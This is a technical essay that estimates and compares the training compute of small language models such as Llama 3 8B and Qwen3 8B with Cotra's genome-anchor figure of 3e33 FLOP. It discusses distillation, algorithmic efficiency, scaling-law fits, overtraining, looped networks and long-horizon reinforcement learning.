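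Put another way, if the rule is right, each chip averaged about 154 trillion FLOP per second while training Llama 3 8B and 273 trillion while training the 70-billion-parameter model, which took 6.4 million GPU-hours.

The most likely explanation is that the chips spent much of their time on something other than useful arithmetic. The figure of 400 trillion is a best case, and it is for a much larger model. Chips are generally less efficient with small networks because the calculations are smaller and moving data takes up a greater share of the time. The comparison between the two Llama models fits this explanation.

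Timing may be part of the reason. The training text for the 8-billion-parameter model ends in March 2023, and the text for the 70-billion-parameter model ends in December 2023. Meta may have trained the smaller model first, before it had finished improving its training software, but this is a guess because the model card does not give the dates of the training runs. Meta credits its software and hardware improvements with making Llama 3 training about three times as efficient as Llama 2 training.

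Some of the difference may be arithmetic that the chips performed but the rule leaves out. To save memory, developers often have the chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can increase the work by up to a third. Comparing tokens with one another adds a little more, as do the tokens beyond 15 trillion implied by the "+" in "15T+". Lost time probably explains very little, because Meta reports effective training time above 95 per cent overall.

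Whatever the explanation, the rule's estimate for Llama 3 8B is too low by at most a factor of six. An H100 can perform no more than about 990 trillion FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision usual in training. Even if every chip had run at that speed for all 1.3 million GPU-hours, the total would have been 4.6e24 FLOP.

### Post-training

These figures cover pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills. IBM gives enough detail about Granite 4.1 to estimate the compute this took. In the first stage, fine-tuning, the model learned from about 4 million selected examples of good answers. This took about 25,000 steps of 4.2 million tokens each, or about 1e11 tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the rule gives 5e21 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training.

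The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training reinforces the better ones. IBM used about 79,000 different prompts over four rounds, with 16 answers to each. If every answer had filled the 8,192-token limit, the model would have written about 1e10 tokens. Generating these tokens and training on them would take less than 1e21 FLOP per pass through the prompts. Even ten passes would add only about 1 per cent to the total.

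Other developers may use much more compute for post-training, and few publish the figures. But post-training would have to use nine times as much compute as pre-training to raise a model's total tenfold.

### Distillation and the compute of the teachers

Small models can also benefit from compute that a developer used to train larger ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can learn much more from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token than from ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next.

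The Qwen team used distillation in post-training for its smaller models, with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teachers. The smaller models trained partly on answers the teachers had written. They also wrote their own answers and learned to match the probabilities a teacher gave for the same text. *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes distillation as significantly better than reinforcement learning in both performance and training efficiency.

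The usual accounting does not count the teachers' training as part of the student's, so the 1.7e24 FLOP for Qwen3 8B leaves it out. Of the teachers, Qwen3-32B took 6.9e24 FLOP to pre-train. Qwen3-235B-A22B took less, about 4.8e24, because it is a mixture of experts that activates 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token.

The Qwen team also used several versions of Qwen2.5, the previous generation, to extract text from PDF documents, clean it up, and write new textbooks, questions and code. These sources supplied trillions of tokens. A deliberately high estimate of the compute this took is 5.2e24 FLOP, which assumes that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 produced all 36 trillion of Qwen3's training tokens at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training that model on 18 trillion tokens, half as many as Qwen3, took about 7.8e24 FLOP.

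| Included in the count for Qwen3 8B | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Its own pre-training | 1.7e24 | 1.7e24 |
| Its own post-training, assumed to add 10 per cent | 2e23 | 1.9e24 |
| Pre-training of the teacher Qwen3-32B | 6.9e24 | 8.8e24 |
| Pre-training of the teacher Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4.8e24 | 1.4e25 |
| All training text written by Qwen2.5 72B | 5.2e24 | 1.9e25 |
| Pre-training of Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8e24 | 2.7e25 |

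Including its teachers, Qwen3 8B took about 1.4e25 FLOP to train, and the most generous count only doubles that. These totals attribute all of the teachers' training compute to a single student, even though Alibaba also released the teachers as products and used them to train several small models.

Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, had a teacher that took more compute to train. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says that Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones in post-training. Adding the 3.8e25 FLOP used to train that larger model brings the total for Llama 3.1 8B to about 4e25. The original Llama 3 8B came out in April, when the large model was still in training. Even 4e25 is nearly eight orders of magnitude below 3e33.

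A model's own compute is the right figure for how much training a network of a given size has received. Cotra's estimate, however, is for a developer who starts with the methods of 2020 and has no stronger model to learn from. If someone cites a small model's abilities as evidence about that estimate, the total should include the teachers' compute, because the model might not have those abilities without its teachers.

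The size of the teachers matters for the same reason. The genome anchor is appealing because a search among networks with few parameters might be enough. By Cotra's count of one parameter per byte, Qwen3-32B is about 40 times the size of a genome and Qwen3-235B-A22B about 300 times. Some of Qwen3 8B's abilities may have been learned by these much larger networks and then copied into the small one. The versions that developers release straight after pre-training are better evidence, because they have not been trained to imitate a teacher. But they still depend partly on larger models, because Qwen2.5 wrote some of their training text.

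## Where the factor of a billion comes from

Cotra's estimate of 3e33 FLOP is about 4.2 billion times the training compute of Llama 3 8B and 1.7 billion times that of Qwen3 8B. It is about 23 billion times that of Qwen3 0.6B, the model whose parameter count is closest to the genome anchor's. Each data point in the anchor takes about as much compute as Qwen3 8B's whole training, so 1.7 billion is also the number of data points in the anchor.

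The gap was already this large when Cotra wrote her report. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took 3.2e23 FLOP, about a ten-billionth of 3e33. Four years later, Meta used a little over twice as much compute to train Llama 3 8B, which has about 1/22 as many parameters but trained on 50 times as much text.

### Experience and computing per second

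Cotra measures training in subjective seconds, and Cotra's figures for GPT-3 work out to three tokens per subjective second. At that rate, Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion training tokens are 5e12 subjective seconds, or about 160,000 years of non-stop reading. Training took 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so each subjective second took 6 × 8e9 × 3 = 1.4e11 FLOP. Under the genome anchor, training takes 3e17 subjective seconds at 1e16 FLOP each.

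FLOP per subjective second: 1e16 ÷ 1.4e11 ≈ 70,000

Subjective seconds: 3e17 ÷ 5e12 = 60,000

Total: 70,000 × 60,000 ≈ 4.2 billion

Each factor is nearly five orders of magnitude. For Qwen3 8B, the first factor is the same and the second falls to 25,000, because the model trained on more text. The product doesn't depend on the exact reading speed. At five tokens per subjective second, the factors for Llama 3 8B would be about 42,000 and 100,000, and their product would still be 4.2 billion.

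The first factor comes from the amount of computing per parameter. In the anchor, each parameter accounts for about 13 million FLOP per subjective second, compared with 18 in the training of Llama 3 8B. The number of parameters doesn't explain the factor, since Llama 3 8B has about 11 times as many as the anchor's model.

Running Llama 3 8B takes a third as much compute per token as training it, or about 5e10 FLOP per subjective second. Cotra put a mouse's brain at roughly 1e12 FLOP per second, based on its 1e12 synapses. By her conversion, Llama 3 8B does about 1/20 as much computing as a mouse's brain and about 1/20,000 as much as a person's.

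### Longer data points, but fewer of them

The factor of 60,000 in experience comes from two differences that partly cancel. A language model in pre-training gets feedback on every token, so each of its data points lasts a third of a subjective second. Each of the anchor's data points lasts about 1.7e8 subjective seconds, which is about 500 million times longer. But Llama 3 8B had 15 trillion data points, about 9,000 times as many as the anchor's 1.7 billion.

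500 million ÷ 9,000 ≈ 60,000

Llama 3 8B therefore received far more feedback than the anchor requires, both in total and per parameter. It had about 1,900 data points per parameter, while the anchor's model would have two or three. The anchor's model would, however, have much more experience between one piece of feedback and the next.

### How overtraining narrows the gap

Most of the feedback Llama 3 8B received came from overtraining. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a network of its size would train on 160 billion tokens, which takes 7.7e21 FLOP. Meta's optimum of about 200 billion tokens would take 9.6e21 FLOP. Cotra's estimate is 390 billion times the first figure, so overtraining narrowed the gap by a factor of about 94.

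The effect is larger for the Qwen models, at a factor of 225 for Qwen3 8B and 3,000 for Qwen3 0.6B. A compute-optimal run for the 0.6B model would use 12 billion tokens and 4.3e19 FLOP, nearly 14 orders of magnitude less than 3e33.

The extra compute also improves performance less than the raw figure suggests. A larger network could have matched Llama 3 8B with less training compute, so a well-balanced run would need less than 7.2e23 FLOP to reach the same performance. It would still need more than 7.7e21 FLOP, because Llama 3 8B predicts text better than the same network would after only 160 billion tokens. If compute is used as a measure of ability, the gap is a factor of between 4.2 billion and 390 billion.

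Measured by tokens per parameter, the anchor's model would be even more overtrained than Llama 3 8B. Its 3e17 subjective seconds correspond to about 9e17 tokens, or 1.2 billion tokens for each of its 7.5e8 parameters, which is more than 600,000 times the ratio for Llama 3 8B. Results on the best balance between parameters and text are of little use for judging such a model, because they come from networks that get feedback on every token.

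### Changing one input at a time

Another way to find the source of the gap is to replace one input in either calculation with its value from the other and recalculate the total. The original totals are 3e33 FLOP for the anchor and 7.2e23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B.

| Input changed | Genome anchor's value | Llama 3 8B's value | Anchor's total with Llama's value | Llama's total with anchor's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
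| FLOP per subjective second | 1e16 | 1.4e11 | 4e28 | 5e28 |
| Length of a data point, in subjective seconds | 1.7e8 | 0.33 | 6e24 | 4e32 |
| Number of data points | 1.7e9 | 1.5e13 | 3e37 | 8e19 |

The largest difference is the horizon, the length of a data point. Shortening it to one token reduces the anchor's total to 6e24 FLOP, only eight times the compute for Llama 3 8B. The other two differences nearly cancel, since the anchor uses 70,000 times as much compute per subjective second but has about 9,000 times fewer data points.

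The horizon has to change a great deal to have this effect. Cotra's range for the genome anchor is one to 32 subjective years, which gives totals from about 5e32 to 2e34 FLOP with the other inputs fixed. A horizon of one day gives 1.5e30, one hour gives 6e28, and one second gives 1.7e25. Whether a transformative model needs long horizons therefore changes the estimate by more orders of magnitude than any other question about it.

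The table treats the inputs as independent, which is true of the anchor's formula but not of ordinary networks. An ordinary network can't do 1e16 FLOP per subjective second with 8 billion parameters. Cotra expected it to have about 3e14, and a network that size would need much more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would train on 6e15 tokens:

6 × 3e14 × 6e15 ≈ 1.1e31 FLOP

This is far more than the table's 5e28 and almost the same as Cotra's median of 1e31 for the short-horizon neural network. A language model with about as much computing power as a brain would therefore account for more than seven of the nine and a half orders of magnitude without any increase in the horizon. The share of the gap that comes from long horizons depends on whether the starting point is a compact model or an ordinary one.

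### Matching the size and counting the backward pass

The comparison so far has been between a network of 8 billion parameters and an estimate for one of 750 million. In Cotra's formula, the number of data points grows with the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, so an estimate for 8 billion parameters is 6.6 times higher:

3e33 × (8e9 ÷ 7.5e8)^0.8 ≈ 2e34 FLOP

Correcting for model size widens the gap to a factor of 28 billion for Llama 3 8B and 12 billion for Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 0.6B needs almost no correction because it is close to the anchor's size. Using its exact parameter count lowers the anchor's estimate to 2.5e33 FLOP and the gap to 19 billion, which is between the corrected figures for the two larger models.

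The correction applies only if the genome sets the size of the whole network. In Cotra's preferred interpretation, the genome sets the number of years-long data points for a large, ordinary network. That number does not depend on the size of the language model chosen for the comparison.

A second mismatch is the backward pass, which makes up two-thirds of the compute in the rule of thumb for language models. Cotra described F as "inference" compute, which usually means the compute used to run a trained model, with no backward pass. Her worked examples about video games and mice don't allow for one either.

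Adding a backward pass would triple Cotra's estimate to 9e33 FLOP, which would also triple its ratio to Llama 3 8B's training compute. Leaving the backward pass out of both figures has the same effect on the ratio, because Llama 3 8B would then count for only 2.4e23 FLOP. The correction might not apply to every training method, though. Cotra mentioned evolutionary methods as one option for long-horizon training, and those have no backward pass because they try out variations and keep the ones that work.

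### Allowing for better algorithms

The remaining correction narrows the gap, because Meta and Alibaba had better methods than those of 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms became about 3.0 times more efficient each year. At that rate, efficiency grew 81-fold over the four years to Llama 3 8B, so the model's 7.2e23 FLOP would be equivalent to about 5.8e25 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Over the five years to Qwen3 8B, efficiency grew 243-fold, so that model's 1.7e24 FLOP would be equivalent to about 4.2e26. The gap falls to a factor of about 50 million for Llama 3 8B and 7 million for Qwen3 8B, or 7.7 and 6.9 orders of magnitude.

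Together, the corrections for size and the backward pass multiply the gap by about 20, which offsets a good part of this:

| Corrections applied | Gap for Llama 3 8B | Gap for Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2e9 | 1.7e9 |
| Same number of parameters | 2.8e10 | 1.2e10 |
| Also a backward pass | 8e10 | 3.5e10 |
| Also algorithms, at 3.0 times a year | 1e9 | 1.4e8 |

The correction for algorithms is arguably unnecessary, or at least too large, because Cotra's "2020 methods" already include two to five years of further development, and both models fall within that period.

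The yearly rate is also very uncertain, and small differences in it compound quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central figure of 6 and a range of 1 to 50.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gap for Llama 3 8B after four years | Gap for Qwen3 8B after five years |
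|---|---|---|
| 1.26 times (Cotra's assumption for the genome anchor) | 1.7e9 | 5.5e8 |
| 2 times | 2.6e8 | 5.4e7 |
| 3 times | 5.1e7 | 7.1e6 |
| 6 times | 3.2e6 | 2.2e5 |
| 50 times | 670 | 6 |

At the highest rate, algorithmic progress alone would close nearly the whole gap. That rate comes from Ho and colleagues, who combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They used families of Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes to estimate how much a given increase in compute raised a model's score. They then counted as algorithmic progress any improvement in leading models that extra compute didn't explain.

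The estimated rate was about 5x a year for the first Llama family and about 4x for the second. For Llama 3.1 it was 20x, with an upper limit of 50x, because extra compute seemed to improve those models less, so more of the progress was attributed to better algorithms. The researchers didn't know why that family was different and trusted its result less. The upper limit also implies that after four years a developer could match GPT-3 with 5e16 FLOP, which would take an H100 about two minutes at Meta's best reported speed. Nobody has come close to that, which counts against the upper limit.

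### Do small models gain as much?

Using a single yearly rate means assuming that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Ho and colleagues made this assumption because they had too little data to test it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the assumption was wrong for some of the most important improvements.

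They started from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.83 a year. To find out where the gain came from, they trained small networks with individual components switched back to older versions and measured how much more compute the networks needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer versions saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate results. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76 times, far short of 22,000.

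The main reason was the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew with the amount of compute. The Transformer was about 8 times more efficient for an easy target and 29 times for a harder one. Extrapolating this trend gives a 352-fold advantage at 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. The largest networks in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure depends heavily on the trend continuing.

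"Small" here refers to training compute, and Llama 3 8B isn't small in that sense, because its training took about 55 times as much compute as the paper's 2023 budget. It had the full benefit of the Transformer, but so did GPT-3, since the design dates from 2017. The Transformer, which is the largest single gain in the paper's account, was therefore already part of the 2020 methods that Cotra assumed, and counting it again would make the correction too large.

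Apart from the Transformer, the paper's tally for 2023 has two gains. One is a factor of 3.7 from the switch to compute-optimal training, in which developers used smaller networks and more text for the same amount of compute. The other is a factor of 2.6 from everything else, some of which came before 2020. Multiplied together, they come to about 10, compared with 27 for three years of threefold annual progress. Overtrained models don't get the first gain, because their developers chose a different balance of network size and text. For Llama 3 8B, that leaves a factor of at most 2.6, plus improvements that the tally omits.

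Better training data is probably the largest omission. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claimed tenfold gain from one carefully filtered dataset, although most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. They estimate the gain from better tokenizers at about 1.7 times. The factor of 2.6 alone would leave a gap of 1.6 billion for Llama 3 8B. Multiplying it by 10 and 1.7 gives 44, which would reduce the gap to about 95 million. Models that can reason at length before answering, such as Qwen3 8B, may need a further adjustment. The paper cites an estimate that this reasoning is equivalent to about ten times as much pre-training compute, though it uses more compute every time the model runs.

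The measured rate also depends on the baseline. In one of the paper's examples, a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. The right baseline for Cotra's estimate is a Transformer from 2020, so rates calculated from 2012 onwards are likely to be too high for it.

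However, the slower progress in small runs may partly reflect what researchers chose to work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithms have improved more for large runs, but suggests that this may be because budgets were growing. If compute had stayed fixed, researchers might have found more ways to improve small runs, as some academic groups do now.

Applying any of these rates to the genome anchor itself is harder to justify. The largest training runs have probably passed 1e26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is still more than seven orders of magnitude below 3e33. If algorithms save proportionally more compute in larger runs, the saving at 3e33 could be much greater than for an 8-billion-parameter model, and multiplying the small model's compute by 81 would understate the correction. However, *GATE* (2025), a paper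 on modelling the economics of AI automation, warns that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they make new ones possible. Efficiency measurements compare models with the same performance, and no model had reached the level in Cotra's estimate when she made it.

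## Whether more compute can make a network of fixed size transformative

Suppose a developer had 3e33 FLOP for training but had to keep the network at 8 billion parameters. The simplest plan would be to train it on far more text. The developer could also redesign the network to do more computation per parameter, or train it on tasks that take much longer to give feedback. These plans differ in how much they could achieve and in how closely they match the genome anchor.

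### More training text

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), gives a formula for how well a language model should predict text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts. It is the average, over many tokens, of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next.

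E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. A / N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. Training on more text shrinks only this last term, so according to the formula, the loss of a network of fixed size cannot fall below E + A / N^α.

Researchers choose the five constants to match the results of real training runs. DeepMind used more than 400 runs, with networks of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study for Epoch AI, recovered 240 of these runs from the coloured dots in one of DeepMind's charts. The original constants matched them poorly, and DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The original fit, with unrounded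 constants, and Epoch AI's corrected one are:

2022 fit: L = 1.6934 + 406.4 / N^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849

2024 fit: L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Training a network of 8 billion parameters takes 4.8e10 FLOP per token, so 3e33 FLOP would be enough to train it on about 6e22 tokens. That is 1.7 billion times as many tokens as Qwen3 8B was trained on.

| For 8 billion parameters | 2022 fit | 2024 fit |
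|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| Extra loss from limited parameters | 0.1778 | 0.1733 |
| Extra loss from limited text, at 15 trillion tokens | 0.0724 | 0.0316 |
| Total loss at 15 trillion tokens | 1.9436 | 2.0221 |
| Total loss at 6e22 tokens | 1.8713 | 1.9905 |
| Total loss with unlimited text | 1.8712 | 1.9905 |

Nearly all of the 3e33 FLOP would therefore be wasted. According to the 2022 fit, training on 6e22 tokens instead of Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion would lower the loss by only 0.07, raising the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct token from 14.3 to 15.4 per cent. According to the 2024 fit, the loss would fall by only 0.03, and the mean would rise from 13.2 to 13.7 per cent.

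A larger network could reach the same loss with far less compute. Reaching a given loss takes the least compute when α × A / N^α equals β × B / D^β. By the 2022 fit, matching the 8-billion-parameter network's limit takes 81 billion parameters, 5.4 trillion tokens and 2.6e24 FLOP. By the 2024 fit, it takes 55 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens and 3.3e23 FLOP, less than half the compute Meta used for Llama 3 8B. By this corrected fit, the original Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, predicts text better than any 8-billion-parameter network trained in the same way could with any amount of data.

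The same method gives 2.9e23 FLOP, or 1.3e23 on the corrected figures, for a compute-optimal run that matches Llama 3 8B as it was actually trained. Multiplying Llama 3 8B's compute by 4 billion would therefore improve its predictions about as much as multiplying the compute of a compute-optimal run by 9, or by 2.6 on the corrected figures. For a network of 7.5e8 parameters, the anchor's own size, the limit is a loss of 2.09, or 2.21 on the corrected figures, and Llama 3 8B is already below both.

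These calculations extrapolate the formula far beyond the runs it was fitted to. Compared with the DeepMind run that used the most text, Llama 3 8B used 30 times as much, and 6e22 tokens is more than 100 billion times as much. The standard error of E in the 2024 fit is 0.03, about as large as the whole gain from extra text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that when the formula was used to predict large runs from small ones, its predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a rival on a large collection of runs. For runs with more tokens than those used in the fitting, the Chinchilla formula's error was more than twice as large as the rival's, though the two did about equally badly on the most distant predictions.

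Part of the difficulty is that most studies vary the ratio of tokens to parameters too little. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested 24 published designs for this, and 13 failed. At 6e22 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter network would have nearly 8 trillion tokens per parameter.

The formula also can't prove that a limit exists, because it assumes that the parameter term stays the same however much text the network is trained on. Storage capacity is a better reason to expect a limit. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, regardless of how long training lasts. That restricts how many facts a network can store. It is weaker evidence of a limit on skills, some of which may take up little space. Better training text or methods could also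 lower the loss without adding parameters, but a developer could make those improvements without using 3e33 FLOP.

### When extra text does harm

Long pre-training can make a network worse once developers fine-tune it, as Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. The formula implies that extra text never makes a network worse, which may be true before fine-tuning. The researchers used three open models whose developers had saved copies at different stages of pre-training, and fine-tuned each copy in the same way.

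One of the models, OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, kept improving throughout its 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, however, the final copy scored up to 3 per cent lower on following instructions, and about 2 per cent lower on several standard benchmarks, than the copy saved at 2.3 trillion tokens. That put it level with the copy from 1.5 trillion tokens.

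To find out why, the researchers trained much smaller networks, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on up to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to networks that had trained for longer. Early in training, a network improves faster than it becomes fragile, but later this reverses, and further pre-training makes the network perform worse after it is modified.

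Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B and 1,900 for Llama 3 8B, so the 7-billion-parameter models may not have been trained long enough for the decline to begin.

The number of tokens may not be the cause. Developers usually shrink the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, towards the end of pre-training. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured how much noise disturbed saved copies of two open models, Apertus 8B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. Both models' sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the developers began to reduce it. SmolLM3 also began to lose more of its abilities in fine-tuning at that point. The researchers acknowledge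 that this evidence is a correlation, and most of their experiments used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

If they are right, developers can avoid much of the harm. Rofin and colleagues found that smaller steps in fine-tuning preserved more of a model's abilities. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that changes to pre-training also help, including higher learning rates and a method that favours less sensitive solutions. Its experiments included networks of 60 million parameters trained on 3,200 tokens per parameter.

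Overtraining can even be the best use of compute if the model gets several attempts at each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 networks with 5 million to 901 million parameters, using a fixed amount of compute for answering so that smaller networks could make more attempts. The best networks were much smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends and were trained on far more text per parameter. This remained true after fine-tuning. Fragility is therefore manageable, and the small gain from extra text is a bigger obstacle to spending 3e33 FLOP this way.

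### Using the same parameters repeatedly

In an ordinary transformer, each token passes once through a stack of layers. A looped transformer sends the result back through some or all of the same layers before predicting the next token. Each loop adds compute but no parameters. Looping is the most direct known way to move an ordinary language model towards the anchor's compact design, which does millions of FLOP with each parameter.

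Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens. The model has two layers at the start, two at the end and four in between that can repeat, so a token passes through 132 layers when the middle four run 32 times. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of 32, and saved compute by backpropagating through only the last eight. Training still took nearly as much compute as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, or about 1.5e23 FLOP.

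They also trained a version without loops on 180 billion tokens. At that point the looped model solved about 10 per cent of the school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark, and the version without loops solved 2 per cent. The looped model had used much more compute, so the comparison is biased in its favour. By the end of training it solved up to 42 per cent, but it solved none when run with only one loop, so its ability to solve these problems depended on looping. It had memorised relatively few facts. Its score on a set of science questions rose from 38 to 49 per cent when the researchers supplied a relevant fact with each question.

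In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained their Ouro models on ten times as much text, 7.7 trillion tokens. The models have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters and send each token through all their layers four times. Training the larger one took about 5e23 FLOP, counting every loop, which is less than a third as much as Qwen3 8B took. It scored 91 per cent on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 62 per cent for the Qwen3 8B base model, but scored slightly lower than that model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The last stages of Ouro's training included a lot of maths and worked answers, so looping may not explain the whole difference in maths scores.

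Zhu and colleagues used artificial tasks to test knowledge and reasoning separately. Small networks stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops. In a task that required long sums without writing down any steps, a two-layer network solved 7.5 per cent of the hardest problems with one pass and 78 per cent with six. An ordinary 12-layer network, which does as much computing as the two-layer network does in six passes, solved 35 per cent. Looping seems to help a network use its stored knowledge without increasing how much it can store.

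Looping can go further on narrow problems. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has only 7 million parameters and improves its answer to a puzzle by running two layers several hundred times. It solved about 45 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which involve finding the rule behind a few coloured grids, and about 8 per cent of the harder ones in ARC-AGI-2. It learned only from puzzles and doesn't handle language, so it shows that a tiny network can do well on one kind of problem, but a virtual worker would need to do far more.

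All these models do far less with each parameter than the anchor's model would:

| Model | Parameters | Loops per token | FLOP per parameter per subjective second, when running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8e9 | 1 | 6 |
| Ouro | 1.4e9 or 2.6e9 | 4 | 24 |
| Geiping and colleagues' model | 3.5e9 | 32, for the middle layers | about 86 |
| Genome anchor | 7.5e8 | about 2.2 million, if an ordinary network looped | 13 million |

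An 8-billion-parameter network would need about 200,000 loops per token to match the anchor's compute per subjective second. Training it this way on the text used to train Llama 3 8B would take 1.5e29 FLOP, still 1/20,000 of the anchor's estimate of 3e33 FLOP.

More loops also bring diminishing returns. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 networks with one, two, four or eight loops. They extended the Chinchilla formula by multiplying the number of looped parameters by r^0.46, where r is the number of loops. By this measure, each looped parameter counts as 1.9 ordinary ones with four loops and 2.6 with eight. A looped network with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

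If that trend continued to 2.2 million loops, the anchor's 7.5e8 parameters would be equivalent to about 600 billion. That is more than Meta's largest Llama 3 model has, but about a 500th of the 3e14 that Cotra expected an ordinary network with the same computing power to have. Schwethelm and colleagues raised the exponent to 0.65 by giving the network several parallel channels between loops, while the shortcut of correcting only the last few loops lowered it to 0.38. They also cite comparisons in which looped models had a worse loss than ordinary ones with the same compute but did as well or better on reasoning, so a formula based on loss may understate the benefit of looping.

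Nobody has run a language model with anywhere near 2.2 million loops. Zhu and colleagues started with eight but cut the number to four because training became unstable. Running the finished models with more loops didn't help either. After fine-tuning for reasoning, the larger Ouro model scored 76 per cent on olympiad problems with four loops and 39 per cent with eight. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats this unreliability as a general problem of looped models and finds it especially pronounced in Ouro.

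### Reasoning tokens and repeated attempts

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering also reuses its parameters, because each token it writes takes another pass through the whole network. To do as much computing as the anchor's model, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model would have to write about 625,000 tokens for each subjective second of experience other than its own reasoning. A looped network passes its full internal state from one step to the next, whereas a chain of reasoning passes on mainly the words the model has written. But a chain of reasoning needs no change to the network's design, and developers can reward chains that lead to correct answers.

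These tokens don't fit neatly into Cotra's units. They could count as thinking time within a single subjective second, which raises the computing per second, or as experience, which makes the task longer but leaves the computing per second unchanged. At three tokens a second, a chain of 32,000 tokens, the longest in Ouro's fine-tuning, would be about three hours of experience. The second reading seems more natural for training, because the model gets no feedback on its reasoning until it has finished.

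More compute can also let the model attempt a problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3 8B solved 73 per cent of the problems in a 2024 maths competition on an average attempt, and 87 per cent with ten attempts at each. It failed a few problems almost every time, and more attempts help little with those. If every problem had been equally hard for it, ten attempts would have solved practically all of them. Outside maths and programming, someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded.

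### Feedback on longer tasks

The remaining option is to use reinforcement learning to train the small network on tasks that take years of subjective time. Under the genome anchor, a data point lasts about five and a half subjective years, in which a language model would process about 5e8 tokens. With 8 billion parameters, generating those tokens and then training on them would take about 3e19 FLOP. The anchor's 1.7 billion data points would therefore take about 6e28 FLOP, which is about 35,000 times the compute used to train Qwen3 8B. This is still only about 1/50,000 of the anchor's estimate of 3e33 FLOP, because an ordinary small network does so little computing per second.

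Storage would matter less here than it does for text. If each task ends in a pass or fail, the result carries at most one bit of information, so the anchor's data points would supply at most 1.7 billion bits. An 8-billion-parameter network can hold about 29 billion bits. This fits Cotra's preferred interpretation, in which the genome indicates how much a model has to learn from slow feedback.

Reinforcement learning in small models is far below this scale. When IBM trained Granite 4.1 8B this way, the longest answers allowed amounted to about 45 minutes of subjective time. One pass through the prompts produced about 1.3 million answers to judge and used less than 1e21 FLOP. The anchor has over 1,000 times as many data points, each more than 60,000 times as long as the longest of these answers.

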